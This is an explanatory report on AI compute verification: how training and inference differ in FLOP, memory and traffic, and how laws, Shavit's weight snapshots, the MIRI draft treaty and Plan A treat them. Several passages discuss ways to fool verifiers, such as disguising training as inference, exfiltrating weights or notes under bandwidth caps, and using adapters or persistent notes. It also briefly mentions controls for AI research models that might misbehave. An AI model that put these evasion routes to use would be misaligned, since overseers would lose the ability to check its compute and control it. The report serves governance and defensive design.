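# Can AI Compute Verification Rely on Separating Training from Inference?

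## How do training and inference differ?

AI compute verification means checking from outside what the chips in a data centre are doing, so that a government or treaty partner does not have to take an AI developer's word for it. Many of the rules it would support limit training (the computation that produces or alters a model) but keep inference (the computation that runs a model for its users) private. Such rules need a sound definition of the difference between the two, and enforcing them requires detecting that difference on the hardware.

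A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Training changes the weights, whereas ordinary inference does not.

The operator runs the chips, and the verifier checks that the operator keeps to the rules. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes the verifier's task as establishing what a cluster of chips is doing without trusting the operator's own report. How hard that is depends on who controls the machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes the customer who rents chips from the company that owns them. A customer controls only the programs it runs, so the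 cloud provider can do the checking from the layers beneath them. An owner controls all the software on the machine and could falsify any reading it reports, unless something in the hardware prevents this.

### One training step

Training repeats a cycle many times. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open guide to training on large clusters, divides the cycle into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update.

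In the forward pass, the model runs a batch of text through its layers in order and predicts each next token. The program compares these predictions with the actual tokens and combines the errors into one number, the loss. It also stores each layer's intermediate results, called activations, because the next stage needs them.

The backward pass starts from the loss and goes through the layers in reverse. For each weight, it computes a gradient, which is how much and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.

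The optimizer then updates the weights to lower the loss. Adam, the usual optimizer, stores two extra numbers for each weight, a running average of past gradients and a running measure of how much they vary, and uses both to set the size of the change.

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives 4 to 60 million tokens as the typical batch size for recent language models. At 10 million tokens per batch, a run on ten trillion tokens makes a million updates. A batch that large rarely fits in memory at once, so engineers split it, run the forward and backward passes on each piece, add up the gradients and update the weights once at the end. The update, which is the stage that changes the model, therefore happens less often than the passes. Inference has no backward pass or update.

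### One inference request

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes the two phases of processing a user's request. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in one or a few forward passes. For every token, each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, in the KV cache for use in processing later tokens. During decode, the model generates its answer one token per step. Each step runs the newest token through the model, reads the entire cache and adds an entry to it. Because of the cache, the chips don't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token.

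The two phases of inference, prefill and decode, load a chip very differently. Prefill consists of large matrix multiplications, so it is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed. Decode has to fetch the weights from memory for a small amount of work each time, so it is limited by memory speed and, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. Prefill is closer to the forward pass of training than to decode, because prefill and the forward pass both process many tokens at once. Recognising inference by its physical pattern therefore means looking for at least two patterns.

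Serving systems used to discard the cache when a request ended. Li and colleagues describe a shift towards keeping it, moving it between machines and reusing it across requests and sessions. Inference can thus store data that persists after a request ends, even when the weights are fixed.

### Kinds of training

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on much less data, to fit it to a task or a style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs called rollouts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training steps make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly do all of these in sequence. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 16 billion weights that went through pretraining,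 two intermediate stages, supervised fine-tuning, optimization on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in that order.

A developer can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the kind now in general use. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a large matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. Training adjusts only A and B. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, this cut the file that the developer has to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The operator can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another within moments, or permanently add BA into W. A merged model has the same size and speed as the original and differs only in the values of its weights.

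### The arithmetic

Limits on training usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications. Two rules of thumb cover most cases. With N weights and D tokens,

training ≈ 6ND FLOP, and inference ≈ 2ND FLOP.

The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight per token because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as much compute, which *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives from the chain rule. For each weight matrix, the chips must calculate how the loss depends on the weights and on the layer's inputs, the latter so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. Each calculation is a matrix product as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP and the total is 6. The update itself adds only a handful of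 operations per weight per batch, which is negligible when spread over millions of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used the estimate to plan experiments at OpenAI, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still counts 2 FLOP for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass.

Training a model with 10^11 weights (100 billion) on 10^13 tokens (ten trillion) takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6×10^24 FLOP. Running the finished model on the same number of tokens takes 2×10^24 FLOP. The example is realistic in size, since the same formula gives about 6.3×10^24 FLOP for training Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has fewer weights but was trained on more text.

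Training takes only about three times as many operations per token as inference. For a model trained on 10^13 tokens, inference will have used as many operations as training once users have run 3×10^13 tokens through it. A data centre's total FLOP alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it ran training or inference.

Fine-tuning the same model on 10^8 tokens takes 6×10^19 FLOP, which is 1/100,000 of the compute used in the original run and no more than serving 300 million tokens to customers. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* estimates that training Llama 3 70B would occupy nearly 19,000 of Google's TPU v5p chips for about 17 days. At the speed assumed there, the fine-tuning job would take one such chip about three days, or twenty chips a few hours. A FLOP threshold that easily catches the original run will miss the fine-tuning job unless it is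 set so low that it also catches a great deal of trivial work.

Training an adapter takes even less compute, though the reduction is smaller than the adapter's tiny size suggests. The forward pass still takes the full 2ND. The backward pass takes another 2ND because it must carry the calculation through every layer, skipping only the gradients of the frozen weights. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives the general formula, which for a small adapter comes to about 4ND, two thirds of the compute for full fine-tuning. This fits a result from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

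The rules of thumb have limits. N must count only the weights active for each token, because many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token, so the formula predicts 222 billion FLOP per training token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the actual figure at about 250 billion. For the four models the paper lists, the formula comes within about a fifth of the paper's figures. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing tokens, which grows with the length of the text and exceeds all the other work at around 64,000 tokens in a large model. Engineers who are short of memory also often discard activations and rerun parts of the forward pass, so the chips may perform more operations than 6ND.

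### Memory and traffic

Serving a model in the common 16-bit precision takes 2 bytes of memory per weight, while training it with Adam takes about 16. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), following *ZeRO* (2019), breaks the 16 bytes down into 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A model with 10^11 weights therefore takes 200 gigabytes to serve and 1,600 to train. With 80 gigabytes per chip, serving it requires three chips and training it requires twenty.

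The eight-to-one ratio varies with the training method, though it looks like a better marker than the three-to-one ratio. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts the 16 bytes per parameter to 7, or to 5 with a further technique, and reports no loss of quality. Adapters save even more memory because the frozen weights need neither gradients nor running averages. Hu and colleagues used them to train GPT-3 in 350 gigabytes, the same amount its weights occupy on their own, whereas full fine-tuning took 1,200.

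A busy inference server can use as much memory as a training job, because it has to store a cache for each conversation as well as the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, Li and colleagues calculate that the cache takes about 320 kilobytes per token, or 10 gigabytes for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. A hundred such conversations at once need about 1,000 gigabytes, in addition to 140 for the weights. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives 1,120 gigabytes for training a model of that size, not counting activations.

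Training and inference differ more sharply in the traffic between machines. In the simplest way of spreading training over many chips, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies must combine their gradients before every update, and with the standard method each copy sends almost twice the size of the full set of gradients. For a model with 10^11 weights and 2 bytes per gradient, that is about 400 gigabytes per copy. Copies that only serve users have no gradients to combine. They receive and send text, which amounts to a few kilobytes for a typical request.

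| Model with 10^11 weights | Full training | Training a small adapter | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 6×10^11 | about 4×10^11 | 2×10^11 |
| Memory before activations or cache | 1,600 GB | slightly over 200 GB | 200 GB |
| Gradients each copy sends per update | almost 400 GB | well under 1 GB | none |
| Weights that change | all | the added ones | none |

The comparison of gradients with text applies to traffic between copies of a model and traffic in and out of the data centre, but the chips inside a serving system exchange far more than text. Large services often run prefill and decode on separate machines, so the cache has to be sent from one to the other, as *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) points out. For the conversation above, the cache is 10 gigabytes. Mixture-of-experts models add to this traffic because each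 token must reach the chips that hold its experts. Zhao and colleagues find that the speed of the links between chips sets the upper limit on how fast such a model can answer. An operator with a legitimate inference business therefore has good reason to want fast links, which a verifier might otherwise take as a sign of training.

### Three separate differences

People who contrast training with inference may have any of three differences in mind, and the three do not always go together.

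The clearest difference is that training changes a model's weights and inference does not. Someone with access to the weights before and after could check this by comparing them. A rule would still have to specify what counts as a change, because an adapter alters the model's behaviour while leaving every original weight the same.

The same chip can do both training and inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded seventeen models doing each on a single NVIDIA processor. The two workloads differ in how they use the chip's time, memory and bandwidth, but the difference is a matter of degree. Pretraining on thousands of chips is nothing like running a chat service, while the table shows that adapter training is much closer to inference, at least in memory and traffic. Measurements are needed to establish how well a power meter or a chip's own sensors can still distinguish adapter training from inference.

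The third difference, in what the model can do afterwards, is the reason for regulating training, but it follows the other two only loosely. Fine-tuning on poor data changes every weight and may make the model worse. Conversely, a model can get better at a task without any training, from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Hu and colleagues noted in 2021 that GPT-3 did respectably this way, but significantly better with fine-tuning. The smaller the advantage of fine-tuning over in-context learning, the less a limit on changing weights restricts what models can do.

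## Which rules limit training but leave inference private?

Two kinds of rules depend on the difference between training and inference. Existing laws attach duties to a model once its training has used more than a set number of FLOP. Proposed agreements between states would ban or license large training runs, and would put inspectors and measuring devices in data centres to catch undeclared runs.

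Both kinds leave inference private, but in different senses. Inference is unchecked if nobody looks at what the chips do while they run a finished model. It is confidential if a verifier checks that the chips do only inference, but doesn't learn what users typed or what the model answered. An operator can hide training among unchecked inference by not mentioning it. To hide training among confidential inference, the operator has to fool the verifier's tests, so agreements that keep inference confidential need tests that work.

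### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights and their safety test results. They also had to declare the location and size of any cluster with fast internal links that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The declaration did not cover what the chips ran. The order also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. That requirement depended on cloud companies being able to recognise when a customer was training a model. President Trump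 rescinded the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example used 1/100,000 of the original compute, far less than a third.

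California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

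None of these measures caps training; a developer may train a model of any size if it carries out the duties. The authorities start from the developer's own count of FLOP. The model with 10^11 weights in the earlier example took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, which is below all three general thresholds. The measures also leave inference unchecked. Some duties, such as incident reports and risk assessments, concern how people use a model, but companies fulfil them with documents, and no instrument in the data centre confirms what the chips did.

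### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify compliance with rules on training without relying on the developer's word. (Chinchilla is a model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 6×10^23 FLOP.) Firmware on each specialised AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep records of each training run detailed enough to prove how it produced the weights in the snapshots. A snapshot with no matching record would be evidence of an undeclared run. Governments would also track chips along the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system.

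Shavit's scheme keeps the developer's models, data and training settings confidential while an inspector establishes that a training run obeyed the rules. It does not cover consumer devices, so whatever happens on them is unchecked. Large chips that serve users also hold weights, so the firmware can capture those too, and the inspector can ask which declared run they came from. Merging an adapter into the main weights would produce new weights that the operator had to explain, however little compute the adapter took. A snapshot of the weights does not include users' conversations. The scheme therefore checks where a model came from and leaves what people do with it to other rules.

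### The MIRI draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed much stricter rules. They expect AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards such systems. It bans all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that exist when the treaty takes effect. Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who may examine the code and data. A note in the same document describes reporting without approval, so the draft is not fully settled on this. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

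The ban would have covered the leading models of its day. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24 FLOP and count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. Training the example model with 10^11 weights would be illegal, but fine-tuning an existing copy would be legal and unsupervised up to 10^22 FLOP, enough for about 17 billion tokens, or more than 160 jobs of the size considered earlier. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities than training compute, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

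Enforcing the limits would require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be kept in a declared facility. Smaller groups could stay outside, where inference would not be checked. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, the chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on altering an existing model in about 73 days. Illegal fine-tuning would therefore be easier than illegal pretraining on unmonitored clusters.

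Inference inside the declared facilities is confidential. The draft lets the verifier use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of work the operator has declared. It also allows caps on the bandwidth between chips. These methods are meant to be narrow enough to keep military secrets and user data from the inspectors. The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and expressly excludes prompting from the development methods the treaty covers.

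If the verifier can't get enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch them off, so the burden of proof falls on the operator. If training and inference were impossible to tell apart at some site, customers would lose their service, but no one would have to take the operator's word. That protection works only if the verifier knows that its methods are failing, so it would not help if the verifier mistook disguised training for ordinary inference.

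### Plan A's two kinds of data centre

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends, but does not predict, a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to sites that both sides audit. The tracing is expected to find 98.5% of existing chips, and the plan assumes that a rival has hidden the rest and is training on them. Companies may keep training new models, but only at the audited sites and under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate.

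All training and experiments take place in research and development (R&D) data centres. Companies still own and run these centres, but American and Chinese auditors make sure that everything done there is logged. The weights and some of the training data go into a database that no human may read directly. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning go into a second database, which researchers on site can read and members of the public can request material from. In the preferred version, almost all algorithms become public at once. Only about one megabyte of data per second may leave the site, partly to stop anyone from stealing a model over the network.

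Under that cap of one megabyte per second, a model with 10^11 weights, which takes up 200 gigabytes, could be smuggled out in a little over two days if nothing else used the link. *Introducing Plan A* states that smuggling out a model would take decades, but at this rate that is true only of models thousands of times larger. Protecting a model of ordinary size would therefore depend on logging everything that leaves.

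Inference data centres do nothing but run approved models. They host consumer chatbots, robots and almost all AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own over many steps). Users may send any request, but an output may leave only if the verifier can confirm that it came from an approved model.

Plan A then sorts inference into three tiers by risk. The extreme tier covers models that do AI research. They need direct access to research computers, so they run inside the R&D data centres, on a cluster that the auditors verify does only inference, with extra controls in case the models misbehave. The high-risk tier covers construction in dangerous fields, such as making robots or chips, and dangerous research, such as work relevant to engineered pandemics. This work runs in the inference data centres, but the operator must log everything the models do, and guards carry the logs to the R&D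 sites for safety researchers to study. The lower-risk tier covers everything else, including chatbots and most corporate work in medicine, law or architecture.

Models may run with zero data retention only in the lower-risk tier, so that the operator keeps no record of the conversation. Even there, only models behind the frontier qualify for it in full, so a customer who wants the newest model must accept some record-keeping. Models without retention still refuse some requests, and automatic filters still check for misuse. Some inspection of content seems unavoidable under this scheme, because without it the system could not detect a lower-risk customer starting high-risk work.

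| Rule | What it limits | What someone watches | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (rescinded) | nothing; duties above 10^26 operations | company reports, location of large clusters | unchecked |
| EU AI Act | nothing; duties above 10^25 FLOP | company notifications and evaluations | unchecked |
| SB 53 | nothing; duties above 10^26 operations | published reports, incident reports | unchecked |
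| Shavit | training runs that break agreed rules | snapshots of weights, training records, chip supply | confidential on large chips, unchecked on consumer devices |
| MIRI draft | training above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for existing models | all large chip clusters | confidential in declared sites, unchecked on 16 H100s or fewer |
| Plan A | place of training, capability of new models | nearly all AI chips | confidential for lower-risk uses, logged for the rest |

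### The case for sparing inference

People get the benefits of AI through inference. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the AI services they already use, such as ChatGPT, and they think being allowed to keep running chips under supervision gives countries a reason to join. They also consider destroying the chips. That would lengthen the time a rule-breaker needed to build something dangerous, but the world would lose every benefit of existing models, and they think monitoring makes destruction unnecessary. Plan A requires any acceptable design to preserve public access to the leading models, partly because people learn more about a model by using it than by reading its test results.

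Users also want privacy, because they bring medical, legal and business matters to these systems. They have more reason to want it when the verifier is a foreign government. A hospital that accepts an American company's automatic filters may well refuse to let Chinese auditors read its prompts, and a Chinese ministry would object to American auditors reading its own. A treaty that required such access would probably lose its signatories.

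Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep inference private than they first appear, because most of the valuable ones concern training. Shavit tries to protect secrets in training too. Plan A deliberately gives them up. It gives a very rough guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under the open design it favours, against 14% under the most closed one. It accepts the leak because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret projects. Under Plan A, a company would keep its weights and much of its customers' data private, but few of its methods.

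The safety argument for exempting inference assumes that running a known model adds little new danger. If the weights are fixed, evaluators can study the model once, before release, and the results should hold for every later copy. Scher and colleagues add that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference. They also argue that it is much easier to check that nobody is making a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research.

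The judgement about August 2025 soon became outdated. *Introducing Plan A* credits the project's earlier forecast with predicting how fast coding agents took over in early 2026. By August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* was urging more government and public visibility into automated AI research, which consists largely of inference. Plan A's extreme tier is a response to this. The plan still treats fixed weights as enough assurance to let a known model answer legal questions unrecorded, but not to let it design its successor unobserved. Scher and colleagues also expected the difficulty, warning that the longer capabilities advance before an agreement begins, the harder it becomes to confirm that chips are used only for permitted purposes, and that it may eventually become impossible.

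### How much a check on confidential inference reveals

Confidential inference requires the verifier to learn one fact about a computation without learning the rest. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that the operator store the full evidence of what its machines did, including business secrets and customer data. The verifier receives only signed hashes, short fingerprints that would no longer match if the operator later altered the evidence. The verifier can then pick records at random and have the operator feed them into a sealed evaluation machine, which reports the result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

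This method fits badly with zero data retention, because the operator has to keep the plain evidence for as long as the verifier may ask for it. A user's conversation could be secret from the foreign inspector but remain on the company's disks for months, so a promise to hide conversations from inspectors can conflict with a promise not to store them. An operator that keeps no records needs a check that either finishes almost immediately or doesn't use the content, such as a limit on what the hardware can send. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, by MIRI's technical governance team, tests such a limit, which a company could use to show that its chips serve customers and do not train new models.

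Inference also becomes less private as the verifier checks more things. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists several possible goals for one system: telling inference from training, confirming that only approved models run, and confirming that nobody uses them for forbidden purposes. In principle, a verifier can determine whether a computation was inference, and which model ran, without interpreting the text. But to rule out forbidden uses, a person or program has to interpret what the model was asked to do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes both the properties of training runs and uses at inference time among the things verification might cover. Negotiations over that broader list would cover much more than a limit on training.

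### Where the politics stand

Governments have so far acted on the weaker kind of rule. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security, and a day later OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, then stop the states from making their own. The blueprint would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the leading models and measure how far AI is improving itself. If Congress also copied SB 53's definitions, a training threshold of 10^26 operations would apply nationwide and inference would remain unchecked.

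The agreements that would check chips are still proposals. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not exist, and they offer a staged version that could begin with smaller steps. Plan A suggests that China might accept a deal because it shares some of America's fears and, being currently behind, would benefit from a deal that kept the two countries level. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing the advance of the most capable models.

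Support for building verification tools is broader than support for any treaty. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for the United States to speed up work on verification technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other, and also to extend its lead over China. The two aims are compatible for now, because a government can fund the tools before deciding whether it wants an agreement.

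## How much can a model gain while its weights stay fixed?

A model can get better at some tasks without any change to its weights, because its performance also depends on the text it receives and on how much computing it does before it answers. A user can put worked examples in the prompt, an operator can let the system keep notes from one job to the next, and either can pay for longer reasoning. The value of a rule that freezes weights depends on how large these gains are. They also matter for rules that leave inference private, which are based on the assumption that a model with fixed weights needs testing only once.

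### Learning from examples in the prompt

Some researchers try to explain in-context learning, the improvement that comes from examples in the prompt, by looking for something like a training step inside the forward pass. They look mainly at attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. An attention layer compares a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector for each earlier token. It then adds up the earlier tokens' value vectors, counting those with the best-matching keys most heavily.

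von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that such a layer can do the work of one step of gradient descent, the simplest kind of training update. Their task was linear regression: given N examples with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, find a W such that Wx predicts y. With step size η, one step of gradient descent changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

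If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after this step is (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). An attention layer that uses the example inputs as keys, the example outputs as values, and the new input as its query can compute the same sum.

Suppose the prompt has two examples, in which 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4, and η is 0.4. Gradient descent moves W from 0 to 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. The attention layer multiplies each example's output by its input and by the new input, and gets the same prediction, 0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 6, without computing W.

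The match is exact for linear attention, a simplified kind that omits the usual normalisation of the scores. von Oswald and colleagues also trained single layers of this kind on regression problems, and the learned weights were close to the theoretical ones. Deeper stacks of layers did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps and behaved like an improved version of gradient descent. The findings cover small models and simple regression problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expect them to explain only part of what happens in larger models.

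### A prompt as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an equivalence that needs no special kind of attention. In each block of a language model, the attention layer passes its output to a small network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the prompt, and a_C the output with it. Leaving the prompt out and changing W by

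ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

gives the same result as keeping the prompt and leaving W alone, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), with a = (1, 1) and a_C = (3, 1). Without the prompt, the multiplication is Wa = (1, 3), and with it, Wa_C = (3, 7). The formula gives ΔW the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). W + ΔW then has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and multiplying it by a also gives (3, 7). The second row of ΔW is twice the first, so ΔW has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. A rank-one LoRA adapter has the same form.

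This change is right for only one token. If the next token has a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 1), the correct result is (1, 3), but the ΔW from the first token would give (2, 4). A prompt therefore corresponds to a different small adapter at every token, whereas fine-tuning produces one adapter for all of them. However, Dherin and colleagues approximated a prompt's effect with a single fixed change in a one-layer model trained on regression. An operator who saved such a change into a model would be altering its weights, so a rule on weight changes would apply.

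In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the formula to current language model designs and tested it on Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. They prompted the model for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and recomputed the weight changes for each new token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model chose the same token as the original every time. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in practice, it matched the original on 87.5% of tokens, and on all of them after a correction for rounding errors.

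### What the equivalences leave open

Neither result shows that large language models learn from prompts by gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. Changing the order of the examples in a prompt changed the model's answers, but order makes no difference to gradient descent on a whole batch of examples. Learning from prompts and gradient descent also differed in accuracy and in how they shifted the model's predictions. At LLaMA's size, some weight matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices have far fewer. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

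Dherin and colleagues' formula holds in large models, but it is an algebraic identity and so is little evidence of learning. It holds for any prompt, including a useless one, and for any weights, including the random ones a model has before training. Dherin and colleagues do offer some evidence that the implied weight changes are useful. In small models trained on regression, these changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and they reduced the error at a similar rate. Goldwaser and colleagues add that being able to rewrite a prompt as a weight change doesn't prove that the model runs a learning algorithm.

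A treaty therefore can't usefully define training as anything equivalent to a weight change, because that definition would include every prompt. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by excluding prompting from the methods it covers. Measuring how much a prompt can improve a model takes experiments, and the most informative ones let the system write part of its own prompt.

### Notes that outlast the conversation

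A model loses what it picks up from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless the system saves some text and supplies it again next time. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACE that does this methodically, using a language model in three roles. As Generator, the model attempts a task. As Reflector, it works out what went right or wrong. As Curator, it turns these lessons into short notes, such as a strategy, a fact about the subject or a common mistake. Each note has counters for how often it helped or harmed. Ordinary software merges new notes into a file and removes duplicates, and the Generator reads the file before its next attempt.

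Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, for all three jobs, so that no improvement could come from a stronger model's knowledge. They tested the system on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated email, file and other applications, and on two sets of questions about financial documents. The system built its notes from practice tasks, and the scores come from separate test tasks.

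| DeepSeek-V3.1 with unchanged weights | AppWorld average | Finance average |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| ACE notes, correct answers available in practice | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE notes, no correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

Filling the prompt with worked examples helped only a little, while organised notes added 17 points on AppWorld and almost 13 on finance. Most of the AppWorld gain remained when the Reflector had no access to correct answers, because whether a program runs or crashes is itself feedback. The system scored 59.4% on AppWorld, close to the 60.3% of the leaderboard's top agent at the time, which IBM built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues offer this only as a rough comparison, since the two agents differ in design. Preparing the AppWorld notes took 357 practice attempts and a little over two and a half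 hours, compared with 1,434 attempts and 15 hours for GEPA, an earlier method for improving prompts.

Notes can also make a model worse. One earlier system rewrote its whole file of notes at every step, and in a single step the file shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no notes. Bad feedback also does harm. In one finance test, ACE updated its notes as it went along without correct answers, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. This kind of self-improvement works best where a model can quickly find out whether an attempt succeeded, as in programming, and should work less well where answers are hard to check.

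The methods have since become more efficient. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that improves both its notes and its procedure for writing them. It beat ACE's accuracy on the practice tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts and finished 13.6 times faster. The paper calls this process training, although no weights change, so an agreement that relied on the industry's use of "training" would be ambiguous.

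In the same experiments, notes written with a strong model lost less of their value when passed to a weaker model than notes from earlier methods did. An approved model could thus benefit from the work of a model that the verifier has never seen. The notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. At about four characters per token, the longest would take up roughly 350 kilobytes. Plan A caps traffic leaving an R&D site at one megabyte per second, so a file of that size could leave in under half a second. The cap would not stop the transfer, though logs might reveal it.

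### Longer reasoning

A model can also spend more computing on each problem by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, making many attempts and choosing the best, or using tools over hundreds of steps. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued that this threatens any rule based on training compute. He suggests a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

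By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. It should perform like a model trained with about 6×10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The model's actual training compute is below every threshold in current law and exactly at the MIRI draft's limit, but it would perform like a model well above them all. The 0.7 is a middle value, based on studies from 2021 and 2023 in which ten times more inference often improved performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. Over four orders of magnitude, that range puts the equivalent model anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

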